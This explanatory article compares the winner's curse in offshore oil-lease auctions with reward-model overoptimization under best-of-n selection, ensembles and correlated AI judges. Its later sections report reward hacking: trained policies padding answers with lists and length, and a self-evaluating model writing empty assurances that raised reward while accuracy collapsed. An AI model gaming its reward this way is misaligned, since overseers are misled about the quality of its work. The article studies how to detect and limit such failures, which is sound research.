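The effect of competition is harder to measure outside the laboratory because more companies bid on tracts that look promising. A tract with many bidders may attract high bids because of the competition or because the tract is good. Compiani, Haile and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Common Values, Unobserved Heterogeneity, and Endogenous Entry*, tried to separate the two explanations in about 2,500 federal lease sales from 1954 to 1983, using the number of companies that already held leases next to each tract. These neighbors can assess the tract more cheaply, so they are more likely to bid. The economists argued that, after accounting for the tract's other features, the number of neighbors is unrelated to its value.

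They estimated that a company with a given opinion of a tract bid more as the number of bidders rose from two to six. It bid slightly less with seven, but that drop could easily be due to chance. In these sales, the pressure to accept a thinner profit margin usually outweighed the larger correction for the overestimate.

The correction grew mostly with the first few rivals. The value that a company should expect if it tied for the most optimistic estimate was clearly lower with four or five bidders than with two or three. The further drop with six or seven was too small to distinguish from chance. Compiani and colleagues explain that once a company assumes that several rivals were less optimistic, learning the same about one more lowers its estimate only slightly. Without the adjustment for tract quality that only the bidders could see, the estimated value rose with the number of bidders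 instead. The evidence was also weaker when the economists left out drainage tracts.

Raising bids against more rivals therefore doesn't prove that a bidder has fallen for the winner's curse. It was a mistake in Kagel and Levin's auctions, because the equilibrium bid there stays about the same as rivals are added, but it may have been sensible in the lease sales. The government gained from it. For a tract of standard quality, expected revenue rose from about $1.5 million with two bidders to $3.6 million with six, in 1982 dollars, but a seventh bidder added only about $10,000.

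Online auctions give bidders even less warning of how many rivals they have. Bajari and Hortacsu (2003), in *The Winner's Curse, Reserve Prices, and Endogenous Entry*, used a model of bidding to measure the curse in eBay coin auctions. An earlier version, *Winner Curse, Reserve Prices and Endogenous Entry*, reports that most activity came at the end of the auction, so earlier bidders could not tell how many rivals they would face. Bidders' average margins appeared slim, and experienced bidders did not behave very differently from newcomers.

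### How far best-of-n moves the outputs

Unlike a bidder, a developer who uses best-of-n chooses the number of competitors and can see all their scores. Developers often compare values of *n* by their KL divergence from the original model, which is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. This formula follows from the first section's weight, *n* · *u*ⁿ⁻¹, for outputs at rank *u* (from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top). The divergence is the average logarithm of that weight over winners, or log *n* plus (*n* − 1) times the average of log *u*, which is −1/*n* for winners. The divergence is 1.84 for 16 outputs and 2.50 for 32, and each further doubling adds about 0.69.

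The formula assumes that no two outputs have the same score. *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an upper limit that is exact only under certain assumptions. For example, if a model answers "yes" half the time and "no" the other half, the best of 16 is almost always the answer the reward model prefers. The divergence is then log 2, or 0.69, rather than the 1.84 given by the formula.

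The formula also doesn't depend on the reward model. Best-of-16 has the same divergence whether the scores are excellent or random, so no value is safe for every reward model. The right *n* depends on how true quality changes with rank.

### Whether the true reward turns only once

Khalaf and colleagues concluded that the average true reward changes direction at most once as *n* grows. If this is right, a developer who sees the true reward rise and then fall has found the best *n* and doesn't need to test larger values.

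Slightly increasing *n* makes the system return outputs ranked above *u* = e^(−1/*n*) more often and those ranked below it less often. This boundary is at the 94th percentile for 16 outputs and the 99th for 100. The increase helps if the quality gained above the boundary outweighs the quality lost below it. Suppose quality rises with rank but falls near the top. As *n* grows, the boundary moves up into the range where quality falls, and once increasing *n* starts to lower expected quality, further increases keep lowering it.

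Khalaf and colleagues state their theorem too generally, for any bounded true reward. The conclusion holds if average quality changes direction at most once as the rank rises, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose outputs between the 50th and 90th percentiles are correct, as are those in the top 1 percent, and all others are wrong. The best of 3 is correct 63 percent of the time and the best of 25 only 29 percent, but the best of 100 is back at 63 percent and the best of 200 reaches 87 percent. A developer who stopped testing at 25 would settle on 3. Such patterns may be rare, but developers can easily check for them by plotting the true reward for every *n* that would be practical for the system.

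### Finding the best n with HedgeTune

HedgeTune is Khalaf and colleagues' method for finding the turning point. For best-of-n, it works as follows:

1. Collect a sample of the original model's outputs, with a proxy reward and a true reward for each.
2. Replace each proxy reward with its rank *u* in the sample, between 0 and 1.
3. For a trial value of *n*, multiply each output's true reward by (1 + *n* log *u*) · *u*ⁿ⁻¹ and average the results. The multiplier is negative below the boundary and positive above it.
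4. If the average is positive, try a larger *n*, and if it is negative, try a smaller one. Stop when it reaches zero, and round *n* to a whole number.

For example, suppose the average quality at rank *u* is *u* − 0.2*u*²⁰. Quality then rises up to the 93rd percentile, where it is 0.88, and falls to 0.80 at the very top. HedgeTune would choose *n* = 18, which gives an average quality of 0.85. With 1,000 outputs, the average would be 0.80. Comparing far too many outputs lowers average quality only slightly here because the top scorers are only slightly worse than those just below them. The drop would be much larger if the top scorers were worthless.

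The researchers acknowledge that the method's main limitation is its need for true rewards. They suggest calibrating once with a strong language model as the judge, or with a reward model that is too expensive to run on every request. The sample also has to include enough high-scoring outputs. When a system picks the best of 100, half of its winners rank above the 99.3rd percentile, but a random sample of 1,000 outputs has only about seven in that range. A developer with a limited budget should therefore score many outputs with the cheap reward model and have the judge evaluate mostly the top ones, recording their ranks in the full sample.

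HedgeTune also finds one setting that works best on average over the calibration data. If the reward model is reliable on easy questions and unreliable on hard ones, that setting will be too cautious for the easy questions and not cautious enough for the hard ones.

### Soft best-of-n and best-of-Poisson

A developer can also soften the selection itself with soft best-of-n, which returns each of *n* outputs with probability proportional to e^(*λr*), where *r* is the output's score. If three outputs score 3.0, 2.5 and 1.0 and *λ* is 1, the system returns them with probabilities of 57, 35 and 8 percent. Raising *λ* to 4 increases the first output's probability to 88 percent. The system ignores the scores when *λ* is zero and behaves like ordinary best-of-n when *λ* is very large.

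HedgeTune can choose *λ* for a fixed *n* by raising *λ* until higher-ranked outputs among those the system returns no longer tend to be better. If no finite *λ* reaches that point, ordinary best-of-n is not yet selecting too aggressively, and softening it would only reduce quality.

Soft best-of-n also limits how far the outputs can drift. Aminian and colleagues show that if scores lie between 0 and 1, the KL divergence is at most log(*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)e^(−*λ*))). This limit approaches *λ* as *n* grows. With *λ* at 2, the divergence never exceeds 2, whereas ordinary best-of-n with a million outputs would reach almost 13. Their theory and experiments indicate that softening helps most when the reward model is poor.

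Best-of-Poisson varies the number of outputs instead. For each request, it draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean *μ*, adds one, generates that many outputs and returns the one with the highest score. With *μ* at 15, it compares 16 outputs on average, usually between about 8 and 24. Khalaf and colleagues designed it to get nearly the highest possible proxy reward for a given KL divergence. They found that its divergence was less than 0.007 above the theoretical optimum at the same average proxy reward. Policy optimization with a KL penalty has the same optimum, so a developer could use best-of-Poisson to preview the effect of different penalties without training a model for each. But raising the proxy reward efficiently doesn't protect against errors in the proxy, so *μ* needs tuning just as *n* does.

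Khalaf and colleagues first tested the methods on an artificial case with 60,000 responses to a single prompt. They set the proxy equal to the true reward except among the top scorers, where they reversed the relationship. When the reversal affected the top 5 percent, soft best-of-n with the best *λ* achieved about 10 percent more true reward than ordinary best-of-n at roughly 50 or more outputs.

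In a more realistic test, the researchers trained small reward models on the preferences of a larger one, AlpacaRM, which served as the gold scorer. They used between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons, and in some runs they mislabeled a quarter of them to imitate disagreement among people. They then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. Where ordinary best-of-n overoptimized, they could find a value of *n*, *μ* or *λ* that avoided the decline in gold score. In some runs the proxy scores conflicted with the gold scores throughout, and the best choice was to ignore the reward model and return an ordinary output. The researchers chose the best settings using the gold scores, so the experiments show what good settings can achieve when a developer has a trustworthy scorer to select them.

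### The dispute over very large n

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked whether choosing *n* well is enough. They measured a reward model by *ε*, the square root of its average squared error on ordinary outputs, and worked out how much lower the average true reward of best-of-*n* could be than that of a better policy.

The shortfall has two parts. One shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, because a larger sample is more likely to include a good output. The other can grow in proportion to *ε*√*n*, because errors may be concentrated in a few outputs. If only one output in *n* has any error, that error can be as large as *ε*√*n* while the average squared error stays at *ε*². A sample of *n* includes at least one such output about 63 percent of the time.

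The best compromise is an *n* of about *ε*^(−2/3), which leaves a shortfall of about *ε*^(2/3), ignoring constants and logarithms and assuming that good outputs aren't too rare. If *ε* is 0.001, that means comparing about 100 outputs and accepting a shortfall of about 0.01, while the best guarantee any method could offer is about 0.001. Huang and colleagues prove that for some reward models best-of-n has a shortfall of at least about *ε*^(2/3) at every *n*. Their proof concerns worst cases and doesn't show that typical reward models behave this way.

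Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, allows the strength of selection to be set separately from the number of outputs. It subtracts a threshold from every score, discards the outputs that fall below zero, and returns one of the rest with probability proportional to its remaining score. It sets the threshold so that the remaining scores, counting discarded outputs as zero, average a chosen number *β*. Suppose a model's outputs are equally likely to score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. With *β* at 0.1, the threshold is 0.5, and the method returns outputs scoring 0.8 three times as often as those scoring 0.6. With *β* at 0.2, the threshold falls to 0.33, and outputs scoring 0.4 also have a small chance of being returned.

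The method is pessimistic because it limits how strongly any score can count, not because it estimates the uncertainty of individual scores, as the penalties in the previous section do. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no output becomes more than 1/*β* times as likely as under the original model, whereas best-of-n can make an output *n* times as likely. With a suitable *β*, the method achieves the best possible guarantee, which still holds however many outputs the developer adds. In the example, it needs about 1,000 outputs rather than 100. Weights that grow exponentially with the score, like those of soft best-of-n, can miss this guarantee at every setting.

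Huang and colleagues compared the two methods using up to 8,192 outputs per question. For one language model, Phi-3-Mini, the table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single output, on grade-school math problems (GSM8K) and harder ones (MATH).

| Reward model (parameters) | GSM8K: best-of-8,192 | GSM8K: alternative | MATH: best-of-8,192 | MATH: alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
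| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | 4.1 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | 12.1 | 12.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | 13.1 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

The margins of error are about 1 point on GSM8K and 4 on MATH, so the alternative is clearly better only with the smallest reward model on GSM8K. With the three larger reward models, even the best of 8,192 outputs was better than an ordinary one. The comparison also favors the alternative, since the researchers chose its best *β* but left *n* at its maximum. They suspect that the differences are small because the answers are either right or wrong. Their theory also predicts that a well-chosen *n* does nearly as well as possible in this case.

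Adam Block, who worked on that paper, reconsidered the question a year later in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). Sriraman and Block note that in the earlier experiments, a well-tuned best-of-n mostly did better than the alternative or needed fewer outputs. They argue that average reward is often the wrong measure. In open-ended tasks such as conversation, nobody observes a numerical true reward, and evaluators usually ask which of two responses is better. They therefore judged a method by its win rate, the share of comparisons in which its output beats an ordinary output from the original model, and judged the reward model by how many pairs of ordinary outputs it ranks wrongly.

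Measured by win rate, best-of-n with a well-chosen *n* comes within a logarithmic factor of the best guarantee any method could give. Huang and colleagues reached a different conclusion because their worst cases depend on rare outputs with extreme rewards. Such outputs hardly affect the win rate, since a lost comparison counts the same however bad the output is.

Best-of-n can still get worse when *n* is too large, because the possible loss from misranked pairs grows in proportion to *n*. If the reward model misranks one pair in 1,000, then, again ignoring constants and logarithms, the guarantee allows a loss of about a tenth of all comparisons at *n* = 100 and rules out no loss at *n* = 1,000.

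Sriraman and Block propose drawing many outputs and returning a random one from the top 1/*M* of them. With *M* at 16 and 1,600 outputs, the system would choose at random from the top 100. Drawing more outputs locates the top sixteenth more precisely without increasing the pressure on the reward model. By the reward model's scores, an output from the top sixteenth beats an ordinary one 97 percent of the time, the same as the best of 31. But best-of-31 can make the highest-scoring outputs up to 31 times as likely as they were before selection, while the new method makes them only 16 times as likely. The method can't help if the whole top sixteenth is bad, and a developer still has to choose *M*. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-n to remain the usual choice where developers don't need the freedom to keep adding outputs.

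The two papers measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Win rate suits a chatbot whose answers differ mostly in how helpful they are, but it can be misleading where rare failures do serious harm. A system that gives slightly better medical advice than the baseline 95 percent of the time and dangerous advice the other 5 percent has a win rate of 95 percent. Average reward would be a better guide to whether anyone should use it.

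### Stopping on the scores alone

Each of these methods has a setting, and choosing it well takes some knowledge of the true reward. For problems with right and wrong answers, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, a paper by researchers at NEC, proposes a rule that needs only the scores.

The paper explains why a reward model can help at small *n* and do harm at large *n*. Going from one output to two improves accuracy exactly when a random correct answer is more likely than not to outscore a random incorrect one, and ordinary tests of reward models measure this probability. At large *n*, accuracy depends on whether correct or incorrect answers produce more of the highest scores. If the scores in each group are normally distributed, and correct answers have the higher mean but incorrect answers have the larger standard deviation, accuracy first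 rises and then falls toward zero as *n* grows.

Let *D* be the difference between the two means and *S* the difference between the two standard deviations. The highest incorrect score catches up with the highest correct score at roughly

*n* = exp(*D*²/(2*S*²)).

If *D* is 3 and *S* is 1, this happens at about 90 outputs. The estimate is very sensitive to errors in *S*. It would be more than 1,100 if *S* were 0.8, but only 23 if *S* were 1.2.

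The rule applies this formula while the system is still generating outputs. It fits two overlapping normal distributions to the scores so far, without knowing which answers are correct, and assumes that the group with the higher mean contains the correct ones. If the other group has the larger spread and the system has already drawn more outputs than the formula allows, the system stops and returns the highest-scoring output. The system applies the rule to each question separately, so it can stop early on one and continue on another, which a single setting from HedgeTune cannot do. Stopping early also saves the computation needed to generate more outputs.

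The researchers used six highly ranked reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model, covering mathematics, formal proofs and programming. Correct answers had higher scores on average, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more, so the conditions for a late decline in accuracy seem to be common. The researchers report the stopping rule's results mainly for one reward model that overoptimized especially often. On problems where accuracy would otherwise have declined, the rule beat ordinary best-of-n and used far fewer outputs. Where accuracy kept rising, the rule did not improve it, and stopping early in those cases can only give up further gains.

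The rule never stops before 32 outputs because the formula is unreliable for small samples. For some reward models, 32 is too many. In the first section's example of a reward model that scores incorrect answers less consistently, the best choice is *n* = 3, which gives a correct answer 59 percent of the time. With 32 outputs, this falls to 28 percent.

The rule also assumes that the higher-scoring group is the correct one. The researchers found that this assumption rarely failed for their reward models, and they added a safeguard for when it does. But if a reward model consistently gives higher scores to one kind of wrong answer, such as a padded one, the scores alone can't reveal the error. A developer would still need to check some of the selected answers before relying on the rule for a new reward model or kind of problem.

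## Pooling information and combining several judges

A reward model's scores can't reveal an error they all share, but scores from another judge with different faults might. Oil companies had a similar reason to compare information, and they shared some, though less than one might expect.

### Shared surveys and joint bids

Before a sale of wildcat tracts, oil companies hired a geophysical firm to run a seismic survey of roughly 50 tracts. Hendricks and colleagues report in their study of equilibrium bidding that a survey cost about $12 million. Typically six companies paid $2 million each, often without knowing who the others were. All six received the same data but interpreted it so differently that they considered different tracts promising. Each then spent another $500,000 to $1 million on more detailed data for the area.

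Companies that shared a survey saved money but still reached different estimates. Any fault in the data misled all of them, and each made its own mistakes in interpreting the data, so the company with the most optimistic reading still tended to win.

Some companies agreed to evaluate an area jointly, split the exploration costs and coordinate their bids, often by submitting a single joint bid. *Bidding Rings and the Winner's Curse* (Hendricks, Porter and Tan, 2003) quotes the procedure that Mobil described to Congress in 1976. For each tract, every partner named the most it was willing to bid, and the highest figure became the group's bid. A partner that thought this too high could drop out or take a smaller share. To stop partners from pretending to have no interest and then outbidding the group, agreements typically required any partner that won with an unapproved bid to offer the others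 equal shares.

Partners who adopt their highest estimate lose the benefit of averaging. Suppose four companies, whose estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1, form two pairs. If each pair averages its two estimates, the higher result is too high by 0.40 on average. If each pair adopts its higher estimate, the winning pair uses the highest of all four, which is too high by 1.03 on average, just as if nobody had pooled. Mobil's procedure may have worked better because the partners had evaluated the tracts together before naming their figures.

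### The ban on joint bids

In late 1975, the Department of the Interior barred the world's eight largest crude-oil producers, including Exxon, Shell and Texaco, from bidding with one another for offshore leases. Congress passed a similar ban that December. Officials presumed that the companies bid jointly to reduce competition and lower prices. Defenders of the practice replied that many companies could not afford to bid without partners, so joint bids added competitors.

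In *Joint Bidding in Federal OCS Auctions*, Hendricks and Porter (1992) examined both explanations using 2,510 tracts from 1954 to 1979. A shortage of money explains joint bids between large and small companies fairly well. From 1970 to 1973 these bids averaged $9.7 million, in 1972 dollars, compared with $5.5 million when a large company bid alone. Hendricks and Porter think the small partners mostly supplied cash and the large ones expertise. But joint bids among large companies averaged only $5.3 million in those years, so a shortage of money probably isn't the only reason for them.

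Large companies may have teamed up to weaken competition, as the officials suspected, or to improve their estimates. Before 1974, they earned more on tracts they won alone or with one another than on tracts they won with small partners, but this doesn't reveal their motive because weaker competition and better estimates would both raise profits. The public records don't contain the estimates that researchers could use to distinguish between the two explanations.

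The effect on prices also depends on how other companies respond. In 1983, Larry DeBrock and James Smith analyzed joint bidding with a fixed number of potential bidders, but Hendricks and Porter point out that if joint bidding raised profits, more companies would probably enter until the extra profit disappeared.

The ban nearly ended joint bids among the companies it covered, but it may not have made them compete. Hendricks, Porter and Tan cite evidence that after 1975 many pairs of large companies became less likely to bid on the same tracts. They may have specialized in different areas instead of bidding together.

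### Why companies seldom pooled on doubtful tracts

Even when joint bids were legal, they were uncommon. From 1954 to 1970, only 18.6 percent of the bids by the 12 largest bidders included two or more of those companies, and none included more than three. Pooling should have been most valuable on doubtful tracts, where a company risked spending about $1.5 million on a dry well, but joint bids were rarest there.

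Hendricks, Porter and Tan explain this by the winner's curse. Suppose company A has a favorable reading of a tract and thinks it equally likely to earn $8 million or lose $2 million in drilling costs, which makes it worth $3 million on average. Company B has a weaker reading and doesn't bid, because it fears that it would win only if A's reading were poor too. A can then buy the tract for the government's low minimum price and keep nearly all of the $3 million. If the two readings together would show whether the tract was worth drilling, partners could avoid the loss and earn $4 million on average. But large companies usually split joint bids equally, so A would get only $2 million and prefers to bid alone. Giving A more than half solves the problem only in some cases.

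The bids fit this account. Joint bids were rare on tracts with fewer than five large potential bidders. Shell seldom took partners but had a reputation for good information, so its activity near a tract suggests that the tract was promising. On tracts with two to four potential bidders from a group that excluded Shell, 29.5 percent of the group's bids were joint when Shell was active nearby, compared with 9.5 percent when it was not.

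Hendricks and Porter had earlier offered another explanation. A company gains nothing by teaming up with a rival that hasn't surveyed the tract, since that rival is unlikely to bid anyway, and few rivals have surveyed the poor tracts. Hendricks, Porter and Tan now doubt this, because companies could see who took part in the shared surveys or ask a prospective partner for proof of a survey. But the survey firms tried to keep their customers' names secret, so the earlier explanation may still account for some of the pattern.

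### Announcing the lowest estimate

Kagel and Levin tested a simpler kind of pooling, in which the experimenter announced the lowest of the bidders' private signals before they bid. Suppose four bidders compete for an object worth $100, and each receives a signal that can lie up to $12 from that value. If the signals fall at their average positions, they are $92.80, $97.60, $102.40 and $107.20. The best estimate from the lowest and highest signals is their midpoint, which is $100 here.

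Rational bidders should bid more after the announcement. Each bids as if its own signal were the highest, so the bidder with $102.40 expects the object to be worth $95.20 and the lowest signal to be around $88. Learning that the lowest signal is $92.80 raises that bidder's estimate to $97.60. On average, the announcement doesn't raise the estimate of the bidder with $107.20, but that bidder has to bid more to stay ahead of the others.

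The same announcement is bad news for a bidder who has not corrected for the winner's curse. Someone with a signal of $107.20 who planned to bid $103 would have lost $3, and the midpoint of $100 shows that the bid is too high.

Kagel reports that with three or four bidders, the announcement raised the seller's revenue by 38 percent of the predicted amount. With six or seven, it cut revenue by $1.79 per auction, although theory predicted a rise of $1.78. Winners in the larger auctions had been losing money, and correcting their overestimates reduced revenue more than bolder bidding by the others raised it. The detailed data support this explanation, since revenue rose as predicted only where bidders had avoided the winner's curse even without the announcement.

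The most optimistic bidders had not worked out what winning would imply about their own signals, but they responded to someone else's low signal. That signal was unusually informative because the lowest signal in these auctions sets a firm upper limit on the object's value, whereas a pessimistic geologist's report would not set one for an oil tract.

### Open ascending auctions

An ascending auction can release similar information without an announcement. In experiments that Levin, Kagel and Richard published in 1996, the price rose steadily, and bidders could see when a rival dropped out and could not re-enter after dropping out themselves. The last remaining bidder won and paid the price at which the final rival had quit. In equilibrium, the bidder with the lowest signal quits when the price reaches that signal, which reveals it to everyone else. The table gives the winners' average profits.

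| Bidders | Range of signals around the value | Sealed bids: actual (predicted) | Ascending: actual (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, inexperienced | ±$12 | −$1.32 ($5.01) | −$0.78 ($2.25) |
| 7, inexperienced | ±$12 | −$3.75 ($2.76) | −$1.80 ($1.68) |
| 4, very experienced | ±$18 | $3.37 ($6.77) | $1.16 ($2.82) |
| 7, very experienced | ±$18 | $0.76 ($3.86) | $1.01 ($1.01) |

Seeing rivals quit in an ascending auction roughly halved the losses of inexperienced bidders in groups of seven. They still lost money, whereas winners made money on average when the experimenter announced the lowest signal. A rival's exit is a less reliable clue than that announcement because inexperienced bidders often stay in too long. Among very experienced bidders, who had mostly stopped losing money, the ascending format raised the seller's revenue with four bidders, as theory predicts, but not with seven.

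In theory, bidders should have combined their own signal with the first exit price and ignored later ones. They actually combined it with the most recent exit price, and gave that price more weight as more rivals left, which is roughly what they would do if they were averaging everyone's signals. This led to nearly the same prices as the theoretical rule, and a bidder can do it without understanding why winning is bad news.

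### Combining reward models

Developers can average more directly, because they can read the scores of every reward model they run. An ensemble is a group of reward models whose scores a developer combines. Suppose five reward models score two answers. Four give answer A a 3 and the fifth gives it an 8, while all five give answer B a 3.5. Averaging favors A, 4 to 3.5, but taking the worst score favors B, 3.5 to 3. A third rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average, a form of pessimism based on disagreement between models rather than on one model's uncertainty. The variance is 4 for A and 0 for B, so subtracting half the variance puts B ahead, 3.5 to 2.

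The two cautious rules keep one model's inflated score from deciding the outcome, but they can also reject a good answer that one model scores too low. Taking the worst score also requires the models' scores to share a zero point. A reward model trained on pairs learns only the differences between answers to the same prompt, so adding 10 to all its scores for a prompt would not change how it ranks the answers. Its score would then almost never be the lowest, so the model would have almost no effect on the result. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, prevent this by adding a training term that pulls the sum of each pair's two scores toward zero.

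Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested all three rules in a setup like that of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold scorer. They trained five small reward models on the same comparisons, varying only the random seed, which affects the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. In some experiments they mislabeled a quarter of the comparisons.

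Best-of-*n* showed no overoptimization under either cautious rule, even at 12,500 answers. Averaging also prevented overoptimization with clean labels, but not with noisy ones. At the largest *n*, the ensembles' gold scores were up to about 30 percent higher than the average single model's with clean labels, and up to about 75 percent higher with noisy ones. These figures probably overstate the ensembles' advantage, because the comparison uses an *n* that was too large for the single models.

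In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty, which lowers the policy's reward as it moves away from the original model, prevented overoptimization without noticeably reducing performance. Without an ensemble, the penalty had to be 20 times larger, and the policy performed much worse. Using four reward models instead of three helped noticeably, but adding a fifth helped little.

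### Faults that the whole ensemble shares

Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic. They used preferences from humans rather than from a gold scorer. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models with different seeds, then fine-tuned each one into five reward models. They could then compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

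All the reward models of a given size were about equally accurate on ordinary outputs, but two with separate pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. When the largest models selected summaries, a single model's choices beat ordinary summaries 85.3 percent of the time on average, as judged by a still larger reward model. An ensemble with shared pretraining reached 87.3 percent, and one with separate pretraining reached 90 percent. Averaging the scores did about as well as any other rule for combining them. The cautious rules had a slight edge only when smaller reward models scored summaries, which may help explain why they did so well for Coste and colleagues, who also used small models.

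Policies trained against the ensembles still exploited faults that every member had. About 8 percent of the assistant's answers in the preference data contained lists, compared with about half of its answers after training. Summaries of online posts doubled in length. When the policy was rewarded for factual accuracy, its summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. The reward models gave these outputs similar scores, so a penalty for disagreement could not detect the faults.

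Ensembles also require more computation, because every member has to score every output. In 2024, Alexandre Ramé and colleagues proposed averaging the parameters of several reward models into a single model, which takes no more computation to run than any of the originals. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes this as a way to improve reliability on unfamiliar outputs, and mentions another way to reduce computation, in which the members share most of one network but have separate output layers. Both methods keep the members closely related. Eisenstein and colleagues note that researchers had tried parameter averaging only on reward models with the same pretraining, so it does not fix faults that come from pretraining.

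### How much correlated judges can help

Suppose each of *J* judges has an error with variance 1, and any two of their errors have a correlation of *ρ*. The variance of their average error is then

1/*J* + (1 − 1/*J*)*ρ*.

If each judge's error has variance 1, the average error of five judges with independent errors has variance 0.2. With a correlation of one half between errors, the variance is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6, and adding more judges with the same correlation cannot bring it below 0.5. The table applies this to the first section's best-of-16 example, where the true quality of the outputs also has variance 1 and all errors are normal.

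| Judges | Correlation of errors | Variance of average error | Winner's true quality | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.40 | 0.84 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.44 | 0.72 |

Disagreement among the judges is a poor guide to this problem. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that the expected variance among the judges' scores is (1 − 1/*J*)(1 − *ρ*) if no judge is consistently more generous than the others. For the five judges, it falls from 0.8 to 0.4 as the correlation rises from zero to one half, so the panel whose judges agree more is the less reliable one. Afrin and Shihab also prove that the scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If all five judges add a point for lists, their scores look exactly as they would if answers with lists were a point better.

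*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) reaches a matching result for policies trained on an ensemble of reward models. If the models are right on average, the policy's true reward approaches the best achievable as the ensemble grows. If they share a bias, the policy instead approaches the policy that scores best on the biased average.

### How independent current judges are

The average of *J* judges whose errors have correlation *ρ* is as accurate as the average of *J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)*ρ*) independent judges. Five judges with a correlation of one half are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) estimated this number for nine language models from seven families, which judged how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. On the main set of 1,000 items, each labeled by 100 people, the correlation was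 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas the expected number for independent judges would have been less than one.

The majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best of the nine judges was right 71.8 percent of the time. On two other sets, the best judge beat the majority by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Choosing the best judge in hindsight overstates its accuracy, but with 1,000 items it should do so by no more than about two points.

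The errors of more capable judges aren't necessarily more independent. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had several panels choose the better response in each of 400 pairs from a reward-model benchmark. "Frontier" in the table means three Gemini models plus GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Correlation of errors | Equivalent independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
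|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| 6 frontier models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| All 11 models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

The frontier models made few mistakes, but they tended to make the same ones, even when they came from different companies. Adding five much weaker judges doubled the panel's independence and slightly improved the majority vote. GPT, Claude and Grok still did better by themselves, so more independent judges are worth adding only if they are accurate enough. On a second set of comparisons, about safety, the frontier models were much less accurate, and the full panel of 11 did best.

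These two studies count votes on fixed items. Selection is a harder test because it favors outputs that the judges overrate. Afrin and Shihab had five reward models choose among 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school mathematics problems. Averaging all five models' scores raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points over a single model (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8) and greatly reduced the overestimate. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores clearly beat the plain average. However, only 3 percent of the answers, all written by a language model, were correct, so differences between the methods would have been hard to detect.

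Longer training makes faults that judges share easier to see. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a model on mathematics problems by asking an evaluator whether each answer was correct and rewarding answers for which "yes" was likely. When the model evaluated itself, its accuracy rose from about 30 percent to over 90, then collapsed with further training while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write empty assurances such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer". Averaging the verdicts of four models from different families made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed because most of the evaluators scored the same phrases highly.

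### Making judges' errors differ

Changing the random seed is the easiest way to get another judge, but one of the least useful. In an experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the errors of two judges that differed only in their training seed had a correlation of nearly 0.4, compared with 0.24 for different models. Changing the form of the question didn't reliably help either. Eisenstein and colleagues found that pretraining the judges separately did help. A developer who can't do that can use judges from different model families, or mix stronger and weaker ones as in the last row of the table.

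The judges should also differ from the model they evaluate. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models used as judges overstate the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the judge's own company or family. A judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake.

Judges that rely on different kinds of evidence are likely to differ the most. For example, confident phrasing doesn't affect a program that runs code or compares an answer with a known solution. Even a little of this evidence can help. When Rentschler and Roberts gave their single evaluator the correct answer for 1 percent of the training problems, accuracy declined only slightly instead of collapsing, and with 10 percent it stayed stable.

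### Testing whether they differ

To measure the correlation, a developer needs a few hundred prompts with several outputs each and a trustworthy measure of their quality. The test works as follows:

1. Put the judges' scores and the measure of quality on the same scale, and subtract quality from each score to get each judge's error.
2. For each prompt, subtract a judge's average error from all its errors. A judge that is equally generous to every answer doesn't change which one wins.
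3. Correlate the errors of each pair of judges, and repeat this for the outputs with the highest average scores, since selection will return those.
4. Shuffle each judge's errors among outputs of similar difficulty and recalculate. If the real correlation is much higher than the shuffled one, the judges share more than trouble with hard cases.

In Kohli's main test, shuffling reduced the correlation between the judges' errors from 0.39 to 0.06. Correlating their raw scores instead would be misleading, because good judges should agree about which outputs are good.

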